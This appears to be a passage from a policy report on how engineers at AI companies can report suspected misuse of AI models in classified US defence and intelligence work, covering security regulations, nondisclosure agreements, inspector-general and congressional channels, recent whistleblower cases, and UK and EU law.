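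LawAI also found a risk in SB 53 for people who use the anonymous channel. They need only good faith to make a report, but the act protects them from retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who made an honest but poorly founded report could have no claim under the act if the company identified and punished them. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which LawAI thinks is too little to deter one of this size, though the employee may also sue for damages.

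### Google and other companies without a published policy

SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, but it does not require them to publish their internal procedures. In December 2025 AIWI said that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing or only fragments of their whistleblowing policies, and in January 2026 it listed all three among the major developers that had yet to publish one. Transformer asked Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta whether they would publish their policies, and neither replied. Another AI company, which AIWI's founder declined to name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

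AIWI infers that unpublished systems are unlikely to be stronger than OpenAI's. This is plausible but far from certain, because a company can run a good hotline and keep its rules private out of habit or legal caution. The unpublished rules matter more at Google than at most companies. Google's Pentagon agreement reportedly gives it no veto over lawful uses, so a report of lawful misuse would depend almost entirely on how Google's own rules treat a customer's conduct. The employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai in April can presumably read those rules, but a senator or a cleared engineer considering a job at Google would have to ask the company for them.

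## Reporting a concern that contains classified information

If the engineer in the hypothetical case described the phone-tracking queries in full through the company hotline, details from a classified network would end up on an ordinary web server. The company's security staff would then have to open an inquiry into the message, whatever they thought of the queries.

### Why a hotline cannot take the details

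OpenAI introduced its 24-hour Integrity Line in April 2024, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described its reporting line as approved for classified information. The people who sort incoming reports usually have no reason to hold a clearance, and a cleared case manager would still lack a need-to-know for most programmes. Cleared staff also may not discuss classified information over unsecured telephones.

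That ban comes from the industrial security rule, 32 CFR Part 117. The current text is on the government's Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) website. The rule applies to any "contract, license, agreement, or grant" that requires access to classified information, so it covers other transaction agreements as well as ordinary procurement contracts.

A company that receives a report of a security violation involving classified information must start a preliminary inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms an actual or suspected loss or disclosure, the company reports it to the government agency that oversees its security. The final report gives the full name and Social Security number of the person primarily responsible, lists any earlier incidents and any discipline, and indicates whether the person deliberately disregarded the rules or was negligent. These provisions make no exception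 for someone who was trying to report an abuse.

An engineer stationed with the customer is in a worse position. A company located on a government facility must also send its report to the head of that facility. If the contract includes the clause *Security Incident Reporting and Procedures*, the government host's procedures govern incidents at sites where the contractor is a visitor. The host could therefore investigate the engineer who complained about it.

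An anonymous message may not stay anonymous, whatever the company promises about hotline metadata, because the inquiry has to establish all the circumstances of the disclosure and few people could have known what the message described. The company cannot offer an amnesty, because the rule requires a graduated scale of discipline for violations, but it could give the lightest discipline for an honest mistake on the hotline. It could also train hotline staff to stop anyone who starts to describe classified work.

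### What the nondisclosure agreement allows

Before getting access to classified information, a person normally signs the U.S. government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (Standard Form 312, or SF-312). In the 2013 edition, the signer promises never to reveal classified information unless they have verified that the government has authorised the recipient to receive it, or the responsible agency has given written permission. The promise covers spoken and unmarked information, so leaving the security labels off a complaint does not exempt it. A signer who is unsure whether something is classified must check with an authorised official before telling anyone not authorised to receive it.

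Under paragraph 10, the agreement does not alter existing rights concerning communications to Congress, reports to an inspector general, or "any other whistleblower protection". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, updated the paragraph because a 2012 statute required this wording (ODNI 2013). A later edition of the form adds a sentence protecting lawful disclosures.

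Paragraph 10 may cover an employer's channels indirectly, though it does not mention them. *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees*, part of the Pentagon's procurement rules, protects reports to, among others, company employees responsible for investigating misconduct. But it gives no right to disclose classified information beyond what other law provides. The engineer can therefore tell a company investigator that something is wrong, but can describe the queries only if the government has authorised that investigator to hear about them.

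The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief* (2018) describes a similar limit for people who work for intelligence agencies, whose protections do not cover disclosures that bypass the procedures for classified material. An engineer would be making a serious mistake to read the carve-out as permission to use the hotline, but a manager would also be wrong to cite SF-312 as a reason never to complain.

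### Duties to report security problems

Nearly everything the industrial security rule requires cleared staff to report concerns threats to secrets. They and their employers must report events that could affect someone's eligibility for a clearance, suspected losses of classified information, and signs of an insider threat, which is the risk that someone will use authorised access to harm national security. An engineer who learned that a colleague had taken a classified file home would have to report it. The rule does not require staff to report a customer's use of a model to track Americans, unless the tracking also put classified information at risk.

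One provision that comes closer requires a company to have a system to verify that people use or keep classified information in its custody only for a "lawful and authorized" government purpose. An engineer could cite this in a report about unlawful queries. The argument would be weak if the data were on the military's own servers and stronger if the engineer's employer hosted them.

The company's duty to report adverse information could affect the engineer personally. Under the rule on eCFR, a company must tell the government about information that reflects badly on a cleared employee's integrity or character, or suggests that the employee might fail to protect secrets. It may not base such a report on "rumor or innuendo". If the employee is assigned to a government site, the company must send a copy to the site's security contact. The rule also says that a company may not be liable for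 defamation over reports it was required to make, citing a 1967 appeals court decision, *Becker v. Philco*.

Quietly giving up classified work also leaves a record, because the company must tell the government when an employee no longer wants access to classified information, and why. If an engineer gave up access in protest at the queries, the company would have to report that protest to a government security agency, possibly before anyone had looked into the concern.

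### A two-stage procedure

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a procedure for concerns that contain classified information. In a workable procedure, staff could first submit an unclassified notice that they have a concern, then discuss it in an approved facility with someone cleared for the programme. This proposal resembles what the rule already recommends for documents. When only a small part of a document is classified, the author should put that part in a separate classified addendum whenever possible.

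The notice would go to a named recipient over an ordinary company system. Since it would contain no allegation, the company would have to commit to holding the meeting, perhaps within five business days, without first asking for more information. OpenAI would probably need to change its policy, because its investigators take up credible allegations and its safety reviewers need context. The company should also agree standard wording for the notice with the customer in advance. Otherwise a careful engineer might ask the customer's security office to check a draft, and so reveal the complaint to the people it is about.

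For the meeting, the company needs a room approved for the classification level and a recipient with both a clearance and a need-to-know. Need-to-know is harder to establish than clearance. Under the rule, the person who holds the information, in this case the reporter, decides whether the recipient needs it, but the need must be for work "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or program". A customer could argue that hearing complaints is not essential to the contract. The company can settle this beforehand by making reviews of suspected misuse a contract task and naming the people who will do them. If it waits until someone has a concern, it may have to negotiate with the customer over who can hear a complaint about that customer.

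If the company has suitable space, its own premises are the better place to meet. When no database is available to confirm a visitor's clearance, the visitor's employer may have to send a letter that names the person to be visited and justifies the visit. A lawyer visiting the headquarters might therefore have to name the engineer in writing to the engineer's customer.

The recipient should begin by explaining what they cannot keep confidential. They are also cleared and have reporting duties, so if the engineer admits to taking a copy of the log home, the recipient must report it. The engineer should bring no documents and describe the queries from memory, and the recipient should write the notes. Having the recipient write them also helps protect the engineer's identity, because anyone who paraphrases classified information in a new document must mark it with their name and position or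 a personal identifier.

### The notice in the hypothetical case

If the engineer wrote in a hurry, the notice might read:

> The intelligence cell at the headquarters I support is using our model to match broker phone data to Americans' names. I saw thousands of queries on the Secret network on Tuesday. I think this is illegal.

This draft gives away the unit, the source of its data, the people it is tracking, the scale of the work and the network it runs on. Some of these facts might be unclassified on their own, and it is no secret that the Defense Department buys commercial data. Together they could reveal a current operation, and the engineer is not entitled to decide alone which of them are safe to send. The last sentence contains no operational detail, but the company knows where the engineer works, so it amounts to an accusation against one headquarters. A safer notice would read:

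> I need to raise a concern in person with an authorised recipient. Please offer me a time this week. Please do not ask me about the subject by email, chat or phone.

The engineer leaves out the customer, the programme, the model and the dates, and does not say whether the concern is unlawful use, a contract breach or a policy breach. The engineer should also leave out screenshots and ticket numbers, because even the ticket for the original slowdown could lead someone to the log. The company could approve a second standard sentence for emergencies, such as "I need to do this today."

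Recipients will sometimes set aside an afternoon for a notice like this and hear only a trivial complaint. That is a minor problem compared with a security inquiry into an engineer who put too much detail in writing.

### Choosing who hears the details

The facility security officer is probably the wrong person to tell, even though these officers hold clearances, know which rooms are approved, and already receive staff reports about security problems. Their job is to protect information and keep the company compliant, so they might treat the complaint mainly as a possible leak. They would also have to consider whether anything they heard about the engineer was adverse information. eCFR's *Procedures*, the section of the rule on company security officials, requires the officer to run the insider-threat programme or be an integral member of it. It would be better for the officer to arrange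 the room and check the recipient's clearance without learning what the meeting is about.

The senior management official has ultimate authority over the cleared facility's operations, and so has the power to act on a concern. They must also stay fully informed about the facility's classified work, which gives them a good claim to a need-to-know. But they are accountable for how the facility is run, they appoint both the facility security officer and the official in charge of the insider-threat programme, and at an AI company they may have helped to win the Pentagon contract. So it is better for the engineer to report to someone else first, and for that recipient to escalate to the senior management official.

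Other executives may be unable to hear the details. A company's board can formally exclude officers and directors from classified access by affirming that they "will not require, will not have" it. If a member of the board's safety committee were excluded, the recipient could give them only an unclassified summary.

A cleared in-house lawyer is better placed to judge whether the queries break the law or the contract. But that lawyer represents the company, and one who negotiated the "all lawful purposes" wording may be reluctant to find that it permits too much or that the customer has breached it. Outside lawyers are harder to consult. A company may not give classified information to attorneys hired solely to represent it in court unless the responsible agency specifically authorises it. The engineer's own lawyer would also need authorisation under SF-312. AIWI's advice to consult an independent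 lawyer before escalating a concern is still sound, but the engineer would have to leave out the classified facts.

A cleared safety researcher, like those on OpenAI's Pentagon deal, could probably tell fastest whether the engineer has interpreted the queries correctly and whether a classifier should have blocked them. But a researcher may have built the safeguard that failed, and depends on the customer for continued access. Reporting to a researcher may also leave the engineer without legal protection. The Pentagon's procurement rules protect reports to company employees who have "the responsibility to investigate, discover, or address misconduct", and someone employed to evaluate models may not qualify. The company could fix this by giving its cleared researchers that responsibility in writing.

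The best recipient is probably an in-house lawyer or compliance officer who had no part in the deal, with a safety researcher as technical adviser. A company should have at least two cleared recipients, so that the engineer can avoid reporting to anyone involved in the problem. Small companies may not manage this, since the rule lets one employee hold several security posts, and a start-up with a dozen cleared staff may have nobody who is both cleared and independent.

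### Special access programmes

Some sensitive military work takes place in special access programmes, which have controls beyond those normally required at the same classification level. The Department of Defense manual for these programmes, dated January 2025, would restrict the two-stage procedure considerably, because it bars staff from reporting fraud, waste, abuse or corruption in one of these programmes through the channels for ordinary classified work. They must instead use channels supplied by the security director of the office that controls the programme, and the programme's facilities must display the details. Staff do not need management's permission to report.

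Read literally, this rules out a company's own channel for such complaints unless the programme's office has supplied or adopted it. A breach of company policy may not count as fraud, waste, abuse or corruption, so the engineer could perhaps still report one internally. Relying on that distinction without advice from the programme's security staff would be risky.

Sending even an unclassified notice over an ordinary network or telephone could be a security violation, because the manual lets officials mark unclassified material for handling only within special access channels. The short notice above should be safe because it contains nothing about the programme, but asking for the meeting in person would be safer.

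The recipient also needs admission to the particular programme, which a government official must approve. A company should arrange this before anyone has a concern, because a sudden request to admit a lawyer would alert the customer. The company's security officer for the programme needs government approval too. The government's programme security manager oversees insider-threat work, recommends who gets access, and may approve the reporting information posted on the wall. An engineer might therefore reasonably question how independent the approved channel is.

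People admitted to a programme must immediately tell a designated official about any litigation that may pertain to it, so the programme would also learn of a later court case. The manual's notification duties cover workplace discrimination complaints too.

### Anonymity on a small team

Suppose a company has 60 cleared staff on defence work, eight of them are admitted to the programme in the hypothetical case, and two of those eight could see the log. An unsigned notice that mentions no programme could have come from any of the 60, so if all are equally likely, each has a less than 2% chance of being the author. If the notice goes to a recipient who handles only this programme, the chance rises to 12.5% for each of the eight. Once anyone mentions the log, only two suspects remain, at 50% each, and if one of them was on leave that week, the other has been identified.

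In practice, suspicion rarely falls equally on everyone. If the engineer had already asked a supervisor why the queries attached names, the engineer might seem three times as likely to complain as anyone else on the programme. The engineer's share of the suspicion would then be 30% among the eight (3/10) and 75% between the two who could see the log (3/4).

The engineer cannot stay anonymous to the recipient in the second stage, because the two of them have to meet. The company can instead offer confidentiality, meaning that the recipient does not pass on the engineer's name unless the law requires it. Someone may still notice who went into the room. The company could therefore have the recipient meet all eight people every month and ask each of them the same questions, so that attending a meeting would no longer mark anyone out. At half an hour each, the meetings would take four hours a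 month.

Routine sampling could also give the company a reason to act that does not point to the engineer. If 1% of the model's queries were of the suspicious kind, a random sample of 500 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^500). The company would need to have been sampling already, since an audit that began the week after the notice would itself be a clue. It would also need the customer's permission to see the queries.

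Adding people to the group that can see the log would help a little. If six of the eight had access, each would have a probability of about 17%. But need-to-know rules are meant to keep such groups small, and a customer could reasonably refuse to widen one just to hide a possible complainant. In a special access programme, the number of people admitted can itself be protected information, so the company might not be able to tell staff how large the group is.

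### Reports that look like insider threats

Every cleared company must run an insider-threat programme, which gathers and combines information suggesting that an employee might misuse their access. Before making a report, an engineer might reopen the log several times, search for the order behind the queries, and ask colleagues who else uses the broker's file. Someone preparing to leak the log might do the same things. The two differ in what they intend and whom they plan to tell, which monitoring software cannot detect.

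The definition of insider threat on eCFR is broad enough to make this worse. It covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", and can include harm to the contractor's or programme's information. A hostile manager could try to stretch it to cover a complaint that might end a contract. That would be wrong, since telling an authorised recipient is not an unauthorised disclosure, and a lawful report is not in itself evidence that someone cannot keep secrets. But the company has an incentive to report the engineer, because missing a real leaker could put its facility clearance at risk, and it has some protection from a defamation claim if the employee is innocent.

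All cleared staff must take insider-threat training every year. The required topics include how adversaries recruit insiders and which behaviour to report, but not how to recognise a lawful report of misconduct. A company could add this topic. It would also fit easily into the training of the staff who run the insider-threat programme, since they already have to study the relevant civil-liberties and privacy rules.

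Separating the two functions would help more. The people who receive concerns should not work in the insider-threat programme, and that programme's staff should not have routine access to files about concerns. The facility security officer has to be part of the programme, which is another reason to choose someone else as the recipient. If monitoring software flags an engineer who has sent a notice, a cleared lawyer who has not heard the concern could review the alert and ask whether the company would have reported the same behaviour by someone who had not complained. The review should take no more than a day or so, and it could not block a report that the rule requires.

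This separation has limits because companies must cooperate with official investigations, which includes handing over security, cybersecurity and personnel records on request. A company that promises not to volunteer concern files therefore still cannot guarantee that investigators will never see one.

The engineer can reduce the risk by reporting what the job has already revealed and leaving any further search to someone authorised to make it. Tracing a slowdown is a legitimate reason to have seen the queries, but going back to count the names is not part of that work and could put the engineer's clearance at risk, even if the concern turned out to be right.

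## Government offices that take reports from contractor staff

A cleared company lawyer may be able to settle very little about the phone-tracking queries. The lawyer can read the contract but cannot demand the tasking order, question the analyst or see the legal advice the headquarters relied on. Under "all lawful purposes" wording, the government also makes the first judgment about what is lawful. The company therefore needs a written procedure for referring concerns to a government office that can get the evidence.

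The procedure should name the office that receives each kind of concern, the person who sends it and the classified network that person uses. The company should also keep an unclassified record of the date and the receiving office. Without this record, the company could not later prove that it had passed the concern on, and the engineer could not prove when the company knew. The engineer must remain free to report directly, because one of the main routes to Congress is open only to individual employees.

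### The contracting officer

A contracting officer can sign, change or end a contract on the government's behalf. Under an other transaction agreement, an agreements officer does this job. This officer is the obvious person to receive a report of a suspected contract breach, such as a use that violates OpenAI's surveillance clause of 2 March. An analyst at the headquarters might sincerely tell the engineer that the queries are fine, but the analyst cannot waive a term of the contract.

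The company would normally make this report, since it is the party to the contract. Federal law protects contractor employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to the government staff overseeing their contract, so the engineer could also make the report without the company. But a contracting officer does not run a confidential hotline and has no fixed deadline for answering a concern about misuse. The officer may also have no need-to-know for the operation, so the engineer could describe the contract clause but not the queries. The officer also works for the organisation that bought the model and may badly want the programme to succeed.

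An AI company that sells through a prime contractor may have no contracting officer to approach. When classified users accessed Claude through Palantir's platform, the government's contract for it was presumably with Palantir, so Anthropic would have had to raise a breach with Palantir first.

### The Pentagon inspector general's hotline

The Defense Department's inspector general runs a hotline that takes complaints about any part of the department, including from contractor staff. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Read Before Filing* invites reports of fraud, waste, abuse, mismanagement and violations of law, rule or regulation. Its examples include bribery and counterfeit parts, but none mentions AI or surveillance. The general wording would still cover unlawful queries, but probably not a lawful use that breached only the contract or the company's policy.

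The same office's *Classified Complaints* lists subjects to report only by secure means, including "intelligence oversight", which includes spying on Americans. For information up to Secret, the office prefers a form on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's main Secret network, but also accepts email there. Top Secret complaints must go by courier or through JWICS, a separate network for more sensitive material, and never by post. An engineer who works on SIPRNet could therefore file from the desk where the queries appeared, although the customer's network administrators might be able to see that someone had visited the hotline's site.

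The courier option has a similar weakness, because the DoD Office of Inspector General suggests that complainants arrange it with their own security office. Calling the hotline first would be safer. It has an ordinary telephone number for questions about the process, and its staff can set up a conversation on a secure line. In the first call, the complainant need not give more information than was in the short notice to the company.

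The hotline accepts anonymous complaints. The engineer would do better to report the phone-tracking queries there than to the local or command inspector general, who answers to the commander of the headquarters. The DoD Office of Inspector General advises that a local or command inspector general can usually resolve a complaint faster, which may be good advice for a routine problem such as broken heating in a barracks. The public filing instructions set no deadline for the hotline to tell a complainant what it has decided.

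### Urgent concerns and the route to Congress

Members of Congress can receive complaints from anyone, but ordinary congressional offices are not suitable for receiving details from a classified network. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA) created a secure way to report an "urgent concern" to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The main category is a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security and more than a policy disagreement. False statements to Congress about intelligence activities and retaliation for reporting an urgent concern also qualify.

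If the queries unlawfully tracked thousands of Americans, there would be a good case for calling them a flagrant abuse, but the engineer might not be able to use the procedure. According to the Pentagon inspector general's *About the ICWPA*, that office takes urgent concerns only from people, including contractor employees, who are assigned to the NSA, the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs spy satellites), the Defense Intelligence Agency or the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The procedure does not cover activities of the military services, the combatant commands or the Secretary's own office, and OpenAI's contract allows its engineers to work at the combatant commands, among other places.

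The inspector general of the intelligence community, whose office is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), accepts urgent concerns from employees of any "contractor to the intelligence community". That phrase could cover everyone at a company that has a contract with an intelligence agency, or only the people who work on such a contract. OpenAI has said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its service, so an OpenAI engineer could not safely assume that the February contract makes them eligible. An ineligible engineer can still make an ordinary complaint, because the inspector general may take complaints from "any person" about unlawful activity within the DNI's responsibilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

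The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint raising an urgent concern appears credible and, if it does, to send it to the head of the agency or the DNI. That official then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first give notice through the inspector general and obtain directions on how to do so securely. The law sets no deadline for giving those directions.

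### Law-of-war violations and questionable intelligence activities

Two Pentagon directives create reporting duties that fit AI misuse better than the general hotline categories do. Directive 2311.01, reissued in 2020, covers the law of war. Under it, an incident is reportable when a commander or other responsible official determines, from credible information, that it may have involved a war crime or another violation of the law of war. An engineer would have something to report under the directive, for example, after seeing users repeatedly approve a targeting tool's recommendations to strike a building they knew was a hospital.

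The directive covers contractor staff who are assigned to, or accompany, a part of the department. An engineer who sits with the unit fits this description much better than one who sees the same outputs from an office in Virginia. Reports normally go up the chain of command, but people may also take them to military police, a military lawyer or an inspector general. Contractors have no military chain of command, so the contract has to tell them whom to inform. The Pentagon's rules on contractors who accompany US forces abroad, reproduced by FindLaw, describe the contract as the only legal basis for the relationship between the department and the contractor. If an AI company's contract omits the reporting duty, the department could struggle to hold the engineer to it.

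The Pentagon requires advanced law-of-war training for private security contractors, interrogators, and technicians who will come into contact with prisoners. Other contractor staff need it only if the contracting officer decides they do. An engineer who supports a targeting system might therefore know less than a prison guard about how to recognise a violation, despite seeing more potential ones.

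Directive 5148.13, issued in 2017, covers questionable intelligence activities, which are those that someone has reason to believe may be unlawful or may violate an executive order, a presidential directive or department policy. The phone-tracking queries fit this definition well because "reason to believe" is a low threshold, and an intelligence unit could break the department's detailed policies on handling Americans' information without committing a crime. Reports go to a supervisor or, where that is impractical, to officials such as a lawyer or an inspector general. Serious matters must go immediately to the Pentagon's senior intelligence oversight official, while components report routine ones quarterly.

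The directive applies only to intelligence and intelligence-related activities, so if an operations or security staff ran the queries, the headquarters could argue that the directive didn't cover them. It is also addressed mainly to the department's own components and personnel, and a contractor's duty would normally come from the contract. The public parts of OpenAI's agreement contain no such duty, though the redacted section on system oversight might.

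An AI company could easily fix this by asking for a contract clause that names the oversight official and permits its staff to report to that official directly. The department would find this hard to refuse, since it already wants such reports from everyone else working alongside them.

### What the 2024 framework required on AI misuse

For about 20 months the government also had rules specifically on reporting AI misuse. The Biden administration issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* on 24 October 2024, alongside National Security Memorandum 25. Under the framework, agencies had to update their policies to include processes for reporting AI misuse, investigating the reports and correcting what they found. For "high-impact" uses, agencies had 180 days to set up ways for "AI operators or other personnel" to report unsafe, anomalous, inappropriate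 or prohibited uses, with protections for those who did.

The framework also required agencies to update their whistleblower protections as appropriate. Agencies were to ensure that all personnel who used AI for military or intelligence purposes could report concerns about improper harm to civil liberties, privacy or safety to the relevant oversight officials. They were also to consider having those officials ensure that complaints procedures existed, including anonymous ones where appropriate. Any misuse found through monitoring was to be reported to agency leaders and, as applicable, to the Secretary of Defense and the DNI.

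The framework would have helped the engineer because it made inappropriate uses reportable, not just illegal ones. For example, it prohibited tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. The term "other personnel" could easily include a contractor. The whistleblower provision less clearly applied to the engineer, since it covered people who "use" AI, and a forward-deployed engineer maintains the system for someone else.

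The framework's protections were limited. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for high-impact AI, including the reporting process, for renewable periods of up to a year. Confidentiality did not cover "significant misconduct", such as violations of law, so the most serious reports might have been the least confidential. The framework also gave nobody a right to enforce it in court. The 180 days ended in April 2025, three months into the Trump administration, and it is unclear how much of the framework any agency put in place.

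In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which must include the framework. The new memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for preventing unlawful surveillance but gives staff no channel for reporting it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), objects that the new memorandum has no equivalent of the old framework.

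EPIC, an advocacy group, is right about the text, but the White House also ordered a new governance policy, with "implementation and reporting requirements", within 90 days. That deadline fell in early September, and no replacement for the staff-reporting provisions appears to be public. The new requirements could include a replacement, or they could only require agencies to send statistics to the White House. A classified annex was due on the same date, but a reporting channel described only there would be of little use to an engineer who had not been told about it.

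Rescinding the framework did not repeal the two Pentagon directives or the urgent concern procedure. The engineer can still report the queries as a possible violation of law or department policy, but can no longer cite a government-wide rule that makes AI misuse reportable in itself.

### Changes to the inspectors general since 2025

All of these routes depend on officials whose independence has come under pressure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one evening, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the number dismissed had reached nearly 20 by June 2026, and that the administration had also put a hold on funding for the inspectors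 general's joint council. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages as well as the dismissals.

Hegseth told senior officers in September 2025 that there would be "no more frivolous complaints, no more anonymous complaints". He ordered Pentagon inspectors general to decide faster, within about a week, whether complaints are credible, and to track people who repeatedly file unsupported ones. Lawmakers from both parties and good-government groups feared that the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowing, as Newhouse (2025) reported in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*.

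Faster screening can help officers under investigation, who can lose a promotion while a baseless complaint sits in a queue, and complainants, who want answers sooner. But a week is a short time to screen a complaint about classified AI use. An inspector with no technical help might decide that the complaint lacked credible evidence when the missing evidence was in the customer's files.

Despite the speech, the DoD Office of Inspector General still accepts anonymous complaints to the department's main hotline, on a web page that uses the name "Department of War", which the administration adopted only weeks before Hegseth spoke. The office has also shown it can still criticise the department's leadership. In December 2025 it published its finding that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending non-public information about a military operation from a personal phone over Signal, a commercial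 messaging app. Senior senators had requested that inquiry, however, and a contractor's engineer could not count on the same attention.

Christopher Fox became the intelligence community's inspector general in October 2025. He had been a senior adviser to the DNI, whose programmes the inspector general oversees, immediately before taking office, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Inspector General*. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) records 1,177 new hotline contacts between October 2025 and March 2026, of which 318 were complaints and seven were urgent concern submissions. In the same period, the office passed 134 matters to other agencies' inspectors general and completed 11 investigations.

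The Intelligence Community Inspector General has a legal right to direct access to all the information it needs, at any classification level, but it has no technical connection to most records outside the DNI's own office. It often has to ask the agency concerned for them, and the people who supply them may be close to the subject of the complaint or even work under that person. The Inspector General warns that this creates opportunities for "concealment or obstruction", and reports substantive delays in getting information during the six months its report covers. This problem matters more here than the volume of complaints, because a complaint about AI queries would depend heavily on logs held by the unit that ran them.

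### The 2025 complaint about the Director of National Intelligence

One urgent concern has publicly tested the route to Congress. In April 2025 an intelligence employee sent the inspector general's office a one-page complaint that, according to the employee's lawyers, deliberately left out the most sensitive information. The employee supplied the classified evidence after investigators asked for it and explained where to send it. Much the same two-stage procedure would suit a company channel. The complaint alleged that someone had restricted an intelligence report for political purposes and that an agency's lawyers had failed, also for political purposes, to report a potential crime. The first allegation concerned Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI.

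Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026) sets out the chronology. The employee completed the complaint on 21 May 2025. Fourteen days later, on 4 June, the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, concluded that the allegations would amount to an urgent concern if true, but could not determine whether they appeared credible. On 9 June, with new evidence, she found the first allegation not credible and still could not assess the second. Nobody told the employee about the 9 June determination until February 2026.

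The employee had already asked, on 6 June, for directions on contacting the committees. The inspector general's office then followed up with the DNI's lawyers at least once a month. The complaint reached the Gang of Eight, the congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence, on 2 February 2026, 257 days after the employee completed it. They had to return it after reading and could not take notes. The employee still had no directions on 24 February, according to a letter in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Warner and Himes, the senior Democrats on the two committees, also wrote that Gabbard's office had cited executive privilege in refusing to give them the unredacted intelligence report.

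Gabbard denied mishandling the complaint. CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals* reports that she said she first saw it about two weeks earlier. Fox blamed the delay on the difficulty of the classification, a 43-day government shutdown and staff changes, and told Congress that Gabbard's acting general counsel had never passed on the request for directions. The Republican chairs of both committees read a redacted version and agreed that the complaint was not credible. PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* reports that Fox would not have classed it as urgent but left Johnson's decision in place.

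The complaint may well have been wrong, but that does not excuse the delay, because the right to approach Congress directly exists for complaints that an inspector general has not found credible. By Fox's own account, the second finding had no legal effect on that right. Whistleblower Aid conceded that Gabbard's lawyers might be "technically correct" that the law sets no deadline for the directions. The missing deadline is the real defect, because it lets an official who is the subject of a complaint hold it up by not answering a letter, or by employing a lawyer who does not pass the letter on.

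In May 2025, between the first contact and the completed complaint, Gabbard placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, who continued to report to her, in the inspector general's office. Gabbard's press secretary said that Kirk was part of a transition team and had found evidence of politicisation by the existing staff. Greenblatt, in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*, called such placements "deeply problematic" and had the same worry about Fox's appointment. Greenblatt was one of the inspectors general dismissed in January 2025, so is hardly neutral, but the objection holds whoever is president. An engineer who takes a concern to this office needs to be sure that nobody in it reports to the official responsible for the programme.

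### Thomas Drake and the official channels

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, is the best-known American to have used these channels and later been prosecuted. After the attacks of September 2001, Drake became convinced that the agency was spying on Americans without warrants and wasting large sums on a data-analysis programme called Trailblazer. Drake told superiors, the NSA's inspector general and congressional investigators. Former colleagues and a congressional staff member complained to the Pentagon's inspector general in 2002, and Drake became an important witness in the resulting audit. The auditors' 2004 report broadly supported the criticism of Trailblazer, but it was classified, and the public did not see even a heavily redacted version until 2011.

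Drake later began to correspond with a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*, sharing information that Drake maintained was unclassified. The FBI searched Drake's house in 2007 while looking for the source of a different story. In 2010 prosecutors brought ten felony charges, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents. The case collapsed just before trial in June 2011. Drake, who had by then lost a career and a pension, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding authorised use of a computer, and received a year's probation and community service.

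Defenders of the official channels point out that prosecutors charged Drake over documents and contact with a reporter, not over the complaints, and that the audit shows that the inspector general took those complaints seriously. The rules have also improved. The Congressional Research Service dates the first executive-branch protections for intelligence staff who report through approved channels to 2012. In a statement to CBS News about the 2025 complaint, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba made the same distinction between unauthorised disclosure, which the agency investigates, and whistleblowing, which Kosiba said the law protects.

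Drake's prosecution was less separate from his use of the inspector general than this argument suggests. His lawyers argued that some of the documents in the indictment were papers kept for the inspector general's audit. John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had helped the Justice Department identify Drake and had improperly destroyed documents relevant to his defence. If Crane was right, going to the inspector general helped make Drake a suspect. Drake was a government employee, and a contractor's engineer would have different legal protections, but the case is one more reason to leave the query logs for the inspector general to collect.

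### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In the UK, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers, including many contractors, who report wrongdoing to their employer or to certain outside bodies. It does not protect disclosures that are themselves crimes. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a government contractor commits an offence by making a damaging disclosure of defence or intelligence information without lawful authority. The 1989 Act has no public-interest defence. The House of Lords ruled in 2002, in the case of former intelligence officer David Shayler, that the lack of such a defence was compatible with the right to free expression, partly because Shayler could have taken his concerns to officials or asked for permission to disclose them.

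An engineer at a British military headquarters would therefore need an authorised recipient before describing any queries, much as in the United States. However, the engineer would have no equivalent of the US urgent concern procedure, which sets deadlines and provides a route to the legislature. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner to receive and investigate such concerns. Parliament adopted neither in the National Security Act 2023.

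The EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive sets stricter requirements for companies. Those with at least 50 workers must generally provide an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The protection extends to contractors and their staff. But the directive does not affect national or EU rules on classified information, or each member state's responsibility for its own national security, and it generally excludes breaches of procurement rules that involve defence or security. A company's channel could therefore meet all the directive's requirements and still be unable to take a report about the queries.

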